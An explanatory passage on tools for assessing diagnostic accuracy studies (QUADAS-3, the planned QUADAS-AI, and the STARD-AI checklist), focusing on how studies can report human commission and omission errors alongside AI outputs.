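Reviewers usually use a tool called QUADAS to judge whether a study is sound, which reporting guidelines do not cover. The University of Bristol, where some of the tool's developers work, now recommends the third version. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson, Rutjes and colleagues, 2026) asks reviewers to compare each study with an ideal trial of the test, and replaces the old section on patient flow and timing with one on analysis.

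Reviewers now rate the risk of bias for each estimate instead of for the whole study, which is the most useful change for studies of human error. A study that checks every flagged case, but none that both the person and the AI called negative, can give a sound commission error rate and an unusable omission error rate. A single rating would be wrong about one of them.

The second version of QUADAS did not cover problems specific to AI, so Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues (2024) set out a plan for an AI version, QUADAS-AI, in *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*. A later review, *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, still lists QUADAS-AI as in development.

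The STARD-AI checklist treats the AI as the test, so a study can satisfy every item and still leave readers unable to calculate how often people made either kind of error. Its required results table compares the AI with the truth and leaves out what the person decided. Authors could add four rows, one for each combination of AI output and human decision, each giving the number of cases, the number checked and the number found to have the problem. They would also need to say how they chose the cases to check.
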